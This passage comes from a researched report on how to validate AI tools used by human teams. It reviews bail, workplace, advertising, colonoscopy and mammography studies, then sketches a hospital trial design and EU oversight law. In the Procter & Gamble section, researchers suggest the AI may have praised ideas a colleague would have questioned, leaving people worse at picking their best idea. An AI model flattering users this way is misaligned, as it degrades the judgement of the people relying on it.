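This is also the only one of the five studies with much evidence about how the machine would have done alone. No hearing left the decision to the formula, but Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range in which its performance must lie. The formula would have imposed bail unnecessarily more often than the commissioners did. The commissioners were clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail decision is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. At the lower weightings they tried, the data did not show whether the commissioners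 or the formula did better.

The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model, to decide the same cases from the same facts. It too would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the commissioners did. Commissioners did about as well with the assessment as without it, so there is no sign of augmentation or synergy.

### Real employees or real customers

One well-known experiment on AI teammates studied real employees but relied on judges to rate their work. Another measured how real customers responded to the work, but people hired online did that work.

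*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a household goods company. The participants worked in research and development or in commercial roles. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair with one person from each area, and with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. In a one-day online workshop, each person or pair produced five ideas for a real problem from their own business unit, then chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts who did not know which group a proposal came from rated its quality from 1 to 10.

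The table shows how far each group's average was above that of employees working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | 0 (baseline) | +0.37 |
| Two employees | +0.24 | +0.39 |

AI clearly helped people who worked alone, and those who had it did at least as well as pairs without it. For pairs, the gain from AI was only 0.15, which is not statistically significant. The best-known experiment on AI as a teammate is therefore good evidence that AI helps individuals, but weak evidence that it helps human teams. Pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for employees working alone without AI, but their advantage over pairs without AI could also be due to chance.

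Everyone with AI also had an hour of training in using it, so the results reflect both the tool and the training. The recommended prompts were probably not essential, since only 38% of participants used them and the rest did equally well.

Without the AI, employees in research suggested more technical ideas than those in commercial roles, but this difference disappeared when they used it. The AI may also have made people worse at judging their own ideas. Pairs without AI chose the best of their five ideas about 50% of the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. The people with AI still ended up with better proposals because all their ideas were better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have praised ideas that a human colleague would have questioned.

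The participants were experienced staff who had reason to try hard because leaders of their business units would see the best proposals. But the researchers fixed the number of ideas, paired people who mostly did not know each other, and ended the work after a day. Nobody measured whether the products sold. The experiment supports the claims that AI improved performance, as judged by experts, and changed people's choices. It provides little evidence of how teams at the company would perform after a year with the tool.

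Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested whether an AI could replace a human partner. They paid online workers $9 to spend 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and randomly paired each worker with another person or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, rewrite text, and choose or generate pictures, but only a person could submit the finished advertisement. They did not tell participants until the end whether their partner was human, but about 95% of those paired with an AI guessed correctly.

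People with an AI partner submitted about 5.8 advertisements each, 50% more than the 3.8 per person in human pairs. A human pair produced more in total, about 7.6. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. The AI teams' text scored 0.32 points higher than the human pairs', and their pictures scored 0.14 points lower. The AI teams' advertisements were also more alike.

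Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two kinds of team did equally well, though the results are compatible with anything from about 6% fewer clicks for the AI teams to 4% more. The cost per click and the time spent reading the report were also similar.

This experiment supports the claim that the AI changed how people worked. For example, they sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. The experiment does not show that AI helped anyone, because it had no group of people working alone. A person with an AI may have produced more than half as much as a human pair only because two strangers slow each other down. The clicks are a real outcome, but they can't show how a company's marketing staff would work with the agent over several months.

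### When field trials disagree

A field trial's result in one clinic may not hold in another. Several studies have tested AI that marks possible polyps, or growths, on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors remove certain polyps, called adenomas, because they can turn into cancer. The usual measure is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

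In the Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the adenoma detection rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it, but patients were assigned only partly at random. Another trial, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, found no significant improvement with AI. A third study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), compared the same Norwegian doctors before and during their use of AI. It used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

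| Study | Less experienced doctors, without and with AI | Experienced doctors, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Danish trial | No significant change | 47.3% and 59.9% |
| *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* | 27% and 42% (not significant) | 43% and 44% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 31.9% and 39.5% | 28.3% and 26.7% |

The Danish trial found a benefit only for experts, while the Norwegian study found one only for less experienced doctors. Both used the GI Genius system, so a different product can't explain the conflict, although the versions may have differed. The studies had different patients, measures and designs. AI does seem to help on average, raising detection by 8.1 percentage points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, but a hospital could not have predicted from that average which of its doctors would benefit.

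There is much less evidence on doctors who use language models. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to June 2025 for studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. They found ten that met their criteria but could combine only two or three for each outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Average effect of the language model | 95% confidence interval |
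|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as accurate | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined score for diagnosis and treatment | 2 | +4.9 points out of 100 | +0.7 to +9.1 |
| Time taken | 3 | +0.4 minutes | −4.2 to +5.0 |

The first interval is so wide that it includes both the possibility that the model makes clinicians almost useless and the possibility that it makes them more than 30 times as accurate. Two studies provide almost no information about how much results vary between studies.

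The second result's statistical significance applies only to the average. Wang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall. It runs from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so a hospital can learn almost nothing from it about what to expect. The quality of written notes improved, but factual error rates of about 26% to 36% undermined the gain.

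A few of the studies did test the AI alone, and clinicians using the model did not always outperform it, so synergy is uncertain here too. Wang and colleagues call for trials in real clinical work, at several hospitals and with common measures. Language models have also changed a lot since the reviewed studies were done.

### What happens to people's own skill

An AI that helps doctors could make them worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after.

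Pedersen and colleagues studied the same question in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table compares only the two periods without AI. An odds ratio below 1 means doctors were less likely to find something after they had used AI.

| | Before using AI | After using AI | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
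| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Polish result is striking because all 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study compared two periods and included no clinics that went without AI throughout. If the clinics were busier that winter, for instance, doctors might have found fewer adenomas for that reason.

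Patients in the later period were also a little younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. These differences do not explain the fall, because adjusting for age and sex makes the apparent loss slightly larger, moving the odds ratio from 0.73 to 0.69. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. The reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients in the earlier period and 40% in the later one.

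Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to the AI pointing things out, and so searched less carefully on days when it was off. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. The effect on patients would be the same either way, but a clinic would need to know the cause, because more practice would help with lost skill, while a reminder might be enough for lost attention.

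In both periods, doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas (the most dangerous kind) per examination, so the growths they missed were probably mostly smaller or less dangerous.

The Norwegian study may have found no loss because it counted only examinations with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so it would not have detected a decline in finding smaller ones.

The Norwegian finding of "no deskilling" is also less reassuring than it sounds. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Of these six doctors, three found more polyps after the AI was removed and three found fewer. Among the less experienced doctors, the apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% largely disappears after adjustment. Several of them did very few examinations in the last period, one only 14, while two who found many polyps did more than 100 each.

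Ordinary practice could also have hidden some loss of skill among the Norwegian doctors, because the less experienced ones reached the last period about two years after they started, on average. Pedersen and colleagues had hoped that the AI would teach doctors to find more polyps by themselves, but they found no evidence that it did.

The two studies give reason for concern that doctors may lose skill when they use AI, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of the loss because neither randomly assigned some doctors to use AI for months and others to work without it.

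### Laboratory and field results side by side

The advertising experiment allows the most direct comparison of laboratory and field results, because paid raters and the public saw the same advertisements. Raters said they were equally likely to click on advertisements from both kinds of team, and people on X clicked on both equally often, so the ratings correctly predicted the field result on this measure.

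The ratings of text and pictures would have been a poorer guide, since a manager who saw only the text scores might have expected the AI teams to win. On X, each extra point for text was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, so the AI teams' advantage of 0.32 points corresponds to about 1% more. For an advertisement that gets 140 clicks per 100,000 views, that is one or two extra clicks per 100,000 views. Ju and Aral regard this as a real gain that is hidden in the overall result. It may be, but they did not randomly vary the quality of the text, and the teams that wrote better text may also have been better in other ways.

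Breast screening allows a rougher comparison. *Performance across different versions* used past Norwegian mammograms to test what appears to be the software used in MASAI. The version used in the trial gave its highest score to 45% of the mammograms taken before an interval cancer. If radiologists had found all those cancers, the rate of interval cancers would have fallen by 45%. In MASAI it fell by 12%, and the confidence interval excludes any fall larger than 35%.

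A gap of this kind is to be expected, because a radiologist still has to agree that something is wrong after the AI gives a high score, and the AI may have reacted to a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) addressed the second problem in an earlier test on the mammograms of 429 Swedish women. Two radiologists checked whether the AI had marked the place where the cancer later appeared. The trial added evidence of how radiologists respond to the AI's marks in routine work, which neither test could show.

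The Norwegian test also gives a hint about synergy in MASAI. The trial's version of the software gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and rated the other 13% lower, so people may well be able to correct some of its mistakes. But this comparison favours people, because radiologists had found all of these cancers. A newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of them, so there may already be less for people to correct.

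The gain of 0.37 standard deviations for individuals at Procter & Gamble is somewhat smaller than the average of 0.53 that Vaccaro and colleagues found for generative AI, mostly outside workplaces. Both found gains, but the tasks are too different for a comparison of their sizes to tell us much.

There is no close laboratory match for bail decisions. The online re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues had no group that worked entirely without the AI's assessment. There is also no laboratory match for the loss of skill, since few laboratory experiments last longer than a single session.

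Unlike the experiment with nursing students, these trials also did not separate good predictions from misleading ones. Overall results from a hospital or a court combine both. In MASAI, for example, the overall rate of interval cancers could fall even if radiologists missed more cancers when the AI gave a mammogram a low score and only one radiologist read it.

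## What would validation in a real setting require?

In a single trial, researchers could score the AI on its own, separate its good advice from its bad, and follow people long enough to see their habits change. The following invented example shows how.

Clinicians in a group of hospitals label each head scan from the emergency department as urgent, to be read by a specialist at once, or routine, to be read by a specialist later in the day. The hospitals are thinking of buying an AI that uses the same two labels. The clinician would see the AI's label and still make the decision.

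### A claim that could turn out to be false

"The AI helps our clinicians" is too vague to test. A better claim is that, over six months, clinicians who see the markings of version 3 of the AI will sort 85% of head scans correctly, compared with 80% for clinicians who don't see them. This claim specifies the people, the product, the comparison, the outcome, the period and the size of the gain. The hospitals should publish the claim before the trial starts, so that nobody can pick a more flattering measure afterwards.

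The five points should be the smallest gain that would justify buying the AI, which may differ from the gain its supplier predicts. The hospitals need a separate limit on missed emergencies, because clinicians could reach 85% by raising fewer false alarms while missing more bleeds.

### Three scores, two groups of clinicians

To test for both augmentation and synergy, the hospitals need scores for the clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together. A trial group with clinicians alone is easy to justify because that is current practice. Letting the AI sort patients with nobody checking would be reckless at this point and might be illegal.

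The hospitals can get the AI's score without such an arm by running the AI on every scan. In the arm without AI, they hide its markings from the clinicians and score them afterwards, so no patient's care depends on the hidden markings.

This works because the AI marks a scan the same way whether or not anyone sees the marks. It wouldn't work for a chatbot, whose answers depend on what the clinician types, or for an AI that adjusts a patient's treatment over several days, since each adjustment would change the patient's later condition. In those cases, researchers might have to settle for a simulation, or for a range of possible scores like the one Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated for the bail formula.

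Sometimes it is unethical to include a trial arm without AI. If earlier trials had shown that the AI prevents deaths, the hospitals could hardly withhold it for another trial. They could still compare a new version with the old one, or two ways of displaying the same advice.

### Randomise scans, clinicians or hospitals?

In the cheapest design, a computer randomly decides for each scan whether the clinician sees the AI's marking. Every clinician reads some scans with the marking and some without, so an unusually good clinician raises the scores of both arms.

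But clinicians carry habits from one scan to the next. Someone who has seen the AI flag thin bleeds along the inside of the skull may start checking there on every scan. If accuracy was 85% with the AI, and this habit raised accuracy without it from 80% to 82%, the trial would find a gain of three points instead of the full five. Habits can also exaggerate the gain. A clinician who has come to expect flags may search less carefully without them, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy clinics, and the arm without AI would then do worse than clinicians who had never used it.

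In triage trials, patients also share a queue. When the AI moves one patient's scan to the front, other patients wait longer, and some of them may be in the arm without AI. The trial could then seem to show that the AI cut waiting times when it had only shifted the waiting from one arm to the other.

Randomising clinicians mostly keeps habits formed with the AI out of the comparison group, but colleagues still talk to each other and share the queue. Randomising whole hospitals deals with both problems, but with only two hospitals in each arm, one well-run hospital could decide the result. Hospitals that intend to adopt the AI anyway can switch it on one hospital at a time, each month, in random order, using those still waiting as the comparison. The analysis must then account for other changes over those months, such as a busy winter.

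Randomising clinicians is probably the best compromise for testing a claim about correct sorting, but testing a claim about waiting times would require randomising whole shifts or hospitals.

### How many scans and how many clinicians?

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real, and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The values 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula correspond to those two choices:

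Scans per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900

The formula assumes that each scan provides independent evidence. If the trial randomises clinicians, this isn't true, because some clinicians are better than others. Fifty scans sorted by one person reveal less about clinicians in general than 50 scans sorted by 50 people. The intra-clinician correlation measures how alike one clinician's results are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different clinicians) to 1 (all the same). The researchers multiply the sample by

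1 + (scans per clinician − 1) × intra-clinician correlation

If each clinician reads 50 scans and the within-clinician correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The trial then needs about 3,100 scans in each arm, or 63 clinicians after rounding up. The two arms together need 126 clinicians and 6,300 scans, so most hospitals would need partners.

Asking each clinician to sort more scans helps less than one might expect.

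| Scans per clinician | Multiplier | Scans per arm | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | About 1,300 | 131 |
| 50 | 3.45 | About 3,100 | 63 |
| 200 | 10.95 | About 9,900 | 50 |

The trial needs at least about 45 clinicians per arm, however many scans each clinician sorts. A hospital with eight clinicians can't make up the shortfall by running the trial for ten years.

Randomising scans would avoid most of this. If the AI helped all clinicians by a similar amount, about 900 scans per arm would be enough, and 36 clinicians could share the sorting. Spillover would offset part of this benefit by narrowing the difference between the arms. Detecting a rise from 82% to 85%, for example, would take about 2,400 scans per arm, and the trial would still underestimate the gain.

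Even the larger trial would be too small to give a precise estimate of missed emergencies. If one scan in ten shows an emergency, each arm of 63 clinicians would have about 315 emergencies. If both arms caught 80% of them, the trial could rule out only a fall in that rate of more than about seven percentage points. Hospitals that care most about missed bleeds should base the sample size on them, which will make the trial several times larger.

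### A first judgement without a new routine

The hospitals need clinicians' first judgements to see which decisions the AI changed. Asking for a first judgement on every scan would slow the work and might reduce the AI's influence.

A reasonable compromise is to ask clinicians for a first judgement on a random tenth of the scans in the AI arm. The clinician clicks "urgent" or "routine" before seeing the AI's marking, and can then revise the answer. This gives about 315 first judgements. If clinicians disagree with the AI on a quarter of them, the hospitals can calculate the switch fraction from 79 disagreements, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This sample is large enough to distinguish a staff that nearly always switches to the AI's answer from one that rarely does, but too small to assess individual clinicians.

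The other nine tenths of the scans provide a check. If final decisions are much more accurate on the scans where clinicians gave a first judgement, asking for that judgement has changed how they work, and the switch fraction may not describe an ordinary shift.

If the AI reorders the queue, clinicians can guess its advice about a scan at the top before they open it. The hospitals could leave the sampled scans in their order of arrival, but only if this would not delay urgent patients. To avoid such delays, the software should also show the marking after a few seconds, even if the clinician hasn't answered.

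### When the truth depends on the decision

To score a decision, the hospitals must know whether the scan showed an emergency. If the clinician marked it urgent, they will usually find out, because a specialist looked at it immediately. If the clinician marked it routine and the later reading also missed the bleed, they may find out only if the patient comes back. In 2017, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

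The problem can reverse the result of a trial. In this example, each arm has 100 emergencies, and the AI actually helps. But staff in the AI arm also recheck routine scans on which the AI and the clinician disagreed, so they find more of their own mistakes.

| | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies marked urgent | 80 | 88 |
| Emergencies missed | 20 | 12 |
| Missed emergencies that come to light | 5 | 9 |
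| Share caught, from hospital records | 80 ÷ 85 = 94% | 88 ÷ 97 = 91% |
| Share really caught | 80% | 88% |

From its records, the hospital would conclude that the AI made its clinicians worse.

The remedy is to check for emergencies in the same way in both arms. A panel of specialists can reread the scans without knowing the arm, the AI's marking or the clinician's decision. To save time, they could read every scan that either the clinician or the AI marked urgent, and a random fifth of the rest. Each emergency they found in that fifth would count as five, but the estimate would be rough because the fifth might contain only one or two emergencies. Some bleeds don't show on a first scan, so the hospitals should also follow every patient for the same period, perhaps 30 days.

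Researchers can't check a decision to jail someone the way a panel can re-read a scan, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges release more people than others. If cases reach judges more or less at random, the people a lenient judge releases provide evidence about those a stricter judge would have detained. This method provides no evidence about people whom every judge detains.

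### Long enough to learn and to forget

A clinician who sorts ten scans a shift will finish 50 in a week, so the hospitals could reach their sample size within a month. They would then learn only how people treat a new tool. If they run the study for six months, they can compare the first month with the last.

At the end of the trial, every clinician in both arms should sort the same set of old scans without the AI. Because random assignment determined who used the AI for six months, a lower score in the AI arm would be much stronger evidence of lost skill than the before-and-after comparisons from Poland and Norway.

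The trial also tests whatever training comes with the AI. Lee recommends that new users practise on a collection of the system's failures and have a card listing when to trust the AI and when to double-check. If the trial includes such training, a hospital that later buys the software but skips the training can't expect the same result.

The supplier should leave the AI unchanged during the trial, except to repair a dangerous fault. If the supplier does change the AI, the researchers should record which version produced each marking and report the results from before and after the change separately.

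### Testing in stages

The hospitals should complete earlier stages before testing with 126 clinicians and live patients. Each earlier stage is cheaper, puts fewer patients at risk and can give the hospitals a reason to stop.

| Stage | What happens | What the hospitals learn | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Clinicians sort old scans, including many that the AI gets wrong | Whether they catch its mistakes | They accept most of the dangerous ones |
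| Silent running | The AI marks live scans, but clinicians don't see the markings | How accurate it is on local patients | It does much worse than the supplier reported |
| Limited live use | A few clinicians use it, and a specialist promptly checks every scan | Whether it fits the work | Delays, workarounds or near misses |
| Full trial | Clinicians work with or without it, by random assignment | Whether the team does better | An independent committee finds signs of harm |

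Skipping the middle stages is risky. The National Academies committee describes an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Beede and colleagues, who studied its introduction, traced the failure to conditions that became apparent only in the clinics. Silent running can reveal problems with local patients and equipment, but limited live use is needed to find out whether staff have time to act on an alert.

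The early stages also help with studying rare failures, which even the full trial may not measure precisely. If the AI marks an emergency as routine once in every 200 scans, the AI arm will include only about 16 such scans. If clinicians catch eight of these errors, the true rate at which they catch them could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The trial gives even less information about rarer failures. A type of failure that never occurs in 3,000 scans could still happen once in every 1,000.

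The simulation can help fill this gap. Suppose that in the simulation, clinicians catch 80% of these emergencies when working alone and 50% when the AI has marked them routine. Silent running shows that the AI makes this mistake on 50 scans in 10,000. Clinicians alone would catch 40 of those 50 emergencies, and clinicians with the AI would catch 25. The AI would therefore cause about 15 extra misses per 10,000 scans, which the hospitals can weigh against the emergencies it helps clinicians find.

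This calculation assumes that clinicians behave in the simulation as they do at work. It is still better than relying on the most experienced staff to notice the AI's mistakes. In AI Frontiers, Morey and colleagues report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from a bad prediction. They also warn against simply patching each failure that a test uncovers, because every test misses some failures and a patch can create new ones.

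Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation for AI developers. The first tests the AI alone, which is fast and cheap. The second tries out designs using substitutes for a real team, such as simulated people. The third uses real participants, and they would reserve it for systems close to release or fields where nobody has yet measured how well teams perform. They would not let the second tier replace the third, because they acknowledge that simulated people probably underrepresent the tiredness, emotion, bias and variety of real users.

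The three tiers classify evaluations differently from the hospital's stages. The third tier would include both a one-hour online experiment with real clinicians and a six-month trial on live patients. A developer may therefore complete all three tiers without collecting any evidence from a workplace.

### What to report

Two guidelines set out what medical researchers should report about such studies. DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers early, small-scale use with real patients, the third of the hospital's stages. Researchers should report who the users were, how they learned to use the system, how often they departed from its advice and why, what errors occurred, and whether anyone changed the system during the study. CONSORT-AI, which Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers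 must state the AI's version, how they handled poor-quality images, what skills users needed and how the AI's output contributed to decisions. They must also analyse its errors or explain why they didn't.

These guidelines would have made several of the existing trials easier to compare. But they cover only reporting, so a badly designed trial can satisfy them. Neither requires a trial to score the AI alone or to record clinicians' judgements before they see its advice. A hospital should therefore read the guidelines while planning its trial, so that it can collect the data they require, and should add those two measurements.

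### After the trial

A good result may not last, because the AI's accuracy can fall even if its software has not changed, for example when a new scanner produces slightly different images or a different group of patients begins to arrive. The National Academies committee calls this concept drift. It recommends regular audits, a central record of unexpected behaviour, and staff whose job is to maintain the AI.

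Logs can provide early warnings. Lee suggests tracking near misses and how often staff escalate a case or return to an earlier version of the system. The panel should keep reading a small random sample of scans to check these signals against the truth. The hospitals could also hide the AI's markings on a few randomly chosen shifts each month, which would show whether the AI still helps and give clinicians some practice without it. They could justify this only while the AI's benefit remained in doubt or the shifts without it were demonstrably safe.

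Software updates need a smaller version of the same validation process. The National Academies committee recommends testing with users before each update, especially one that changes what users see or how the system behaves. The tests should examine how easily users can detect unexpected behaviour and how quickly developers can correct it.

### What the law asks

In the European Union, the most relevant rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

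Article 14 does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some hiring and law enforcement systems. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would normally include an AI that sorts scans. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

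One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, the bodies had published one standard, on how suppliers manage quality. Suppliers therefore still have no official European standard for showing that human oversight works.

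Article 14 may never apply directly to the hospital's AI. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then cover these devices only if the Commission adopted further rules applying them. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the reform is not yet law. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations with a commercial interest in testing, warned that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients.

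In the meantime, medical device law requires the manufacturer to evaluate the clinical evidence for a device and to monitor it after sale. The evidence can come from studies done elsewhere, so nobody has to show that the AI helps the clinicians in these hospitals.

Article 14 would not require a trial like this one either. Morey and colleagues criticize it in AI Frontiers for requiring oversight without examining how AI affects the overseer's decisions. A hospital could train its staff, give them an override button and appoint a competent person to supervise, and its clinicians could still accept most of the AI's mistakes. The first judgements from the trial would reveal this.

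### Too expensive and too slow?

The trial would cost more than testing the AI on stored scans. If three specialists each spent two minutes on every one of the 6,300 scans, the panel's work alone would take 630 hours. If the panel read only the scans that someone marked urgent and a fifth of the rest, this would fall to about 250 hours, assuming a quarter of the scans were marked urgent.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers share platforms and recruit participants through specialist companies, as drug researchers already do. They also point to LMArena, a public ranking of AI models based on volunteers' votes. Shared platforms would make simulations cheaper but would help less with the full trial, because online volunteers can't sort a hospital's emergency scans.

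A better way to save money is for one group of hospitals to run the full trial and publish the results. Other hospitals can then run the AI on their own patients without showing clinicians its output, and test a few dozen clinicians in a simulation. If the AI's scores and the clinicians' responses resemble those in the trial, these hospitals have good reason to expect a similar gain. Hospitals introducing the AI gradually can also draw lots to decide who gets it first, which costs almost nothing.

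Asking staff whether the AI helps would be even easier, but their impressions may be wrong. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Whether the full trial is worth the money depends on how much harm a mistake could do. An office that uses AI to sort its post can skip the trial and see how the system performs in use. A few hundred hours of specialists' time is little to spend on testing a system that will sort hundreds of thousands of emergency scans.

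The objection that the AI will be out of date before the trial ends is harder to answer. Freezing the software for six months gives a clear result, but for a version that the supplier may no longer sell. The hospitals still have the scans, though, so they can run the new version on them and count how many markings change. If 2% change, and clinicians respond to the other 98% as before, the team's accuracy can differ by at most two percentage points, so a five-point gain in the trial would still be at least three points with the new version.

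If 20% of the markings change, that limit is too wide to be useful. The hospitals would have to return to the simulation to find out how clinicians respond to the new advice. They should do the same if the new version gives different explanations or has a reputation for never being wrong, because clinicians may respond differently even to the unchanged markings.

The claim about synergy will probably go out of date first, so the hospitals should score each new version without showing clinicians its output, and compare it with the clinicians' own performance. How clinicians respond to the AI's mistakes may change more slowly, but they also get less practice at catching mistakes as the AI improves. A trial of an old version therefore can't guarantee that they will catch a new version's rarer mistakes. The hospitals would need to keep testing this in simulations for as long as they use the AI.
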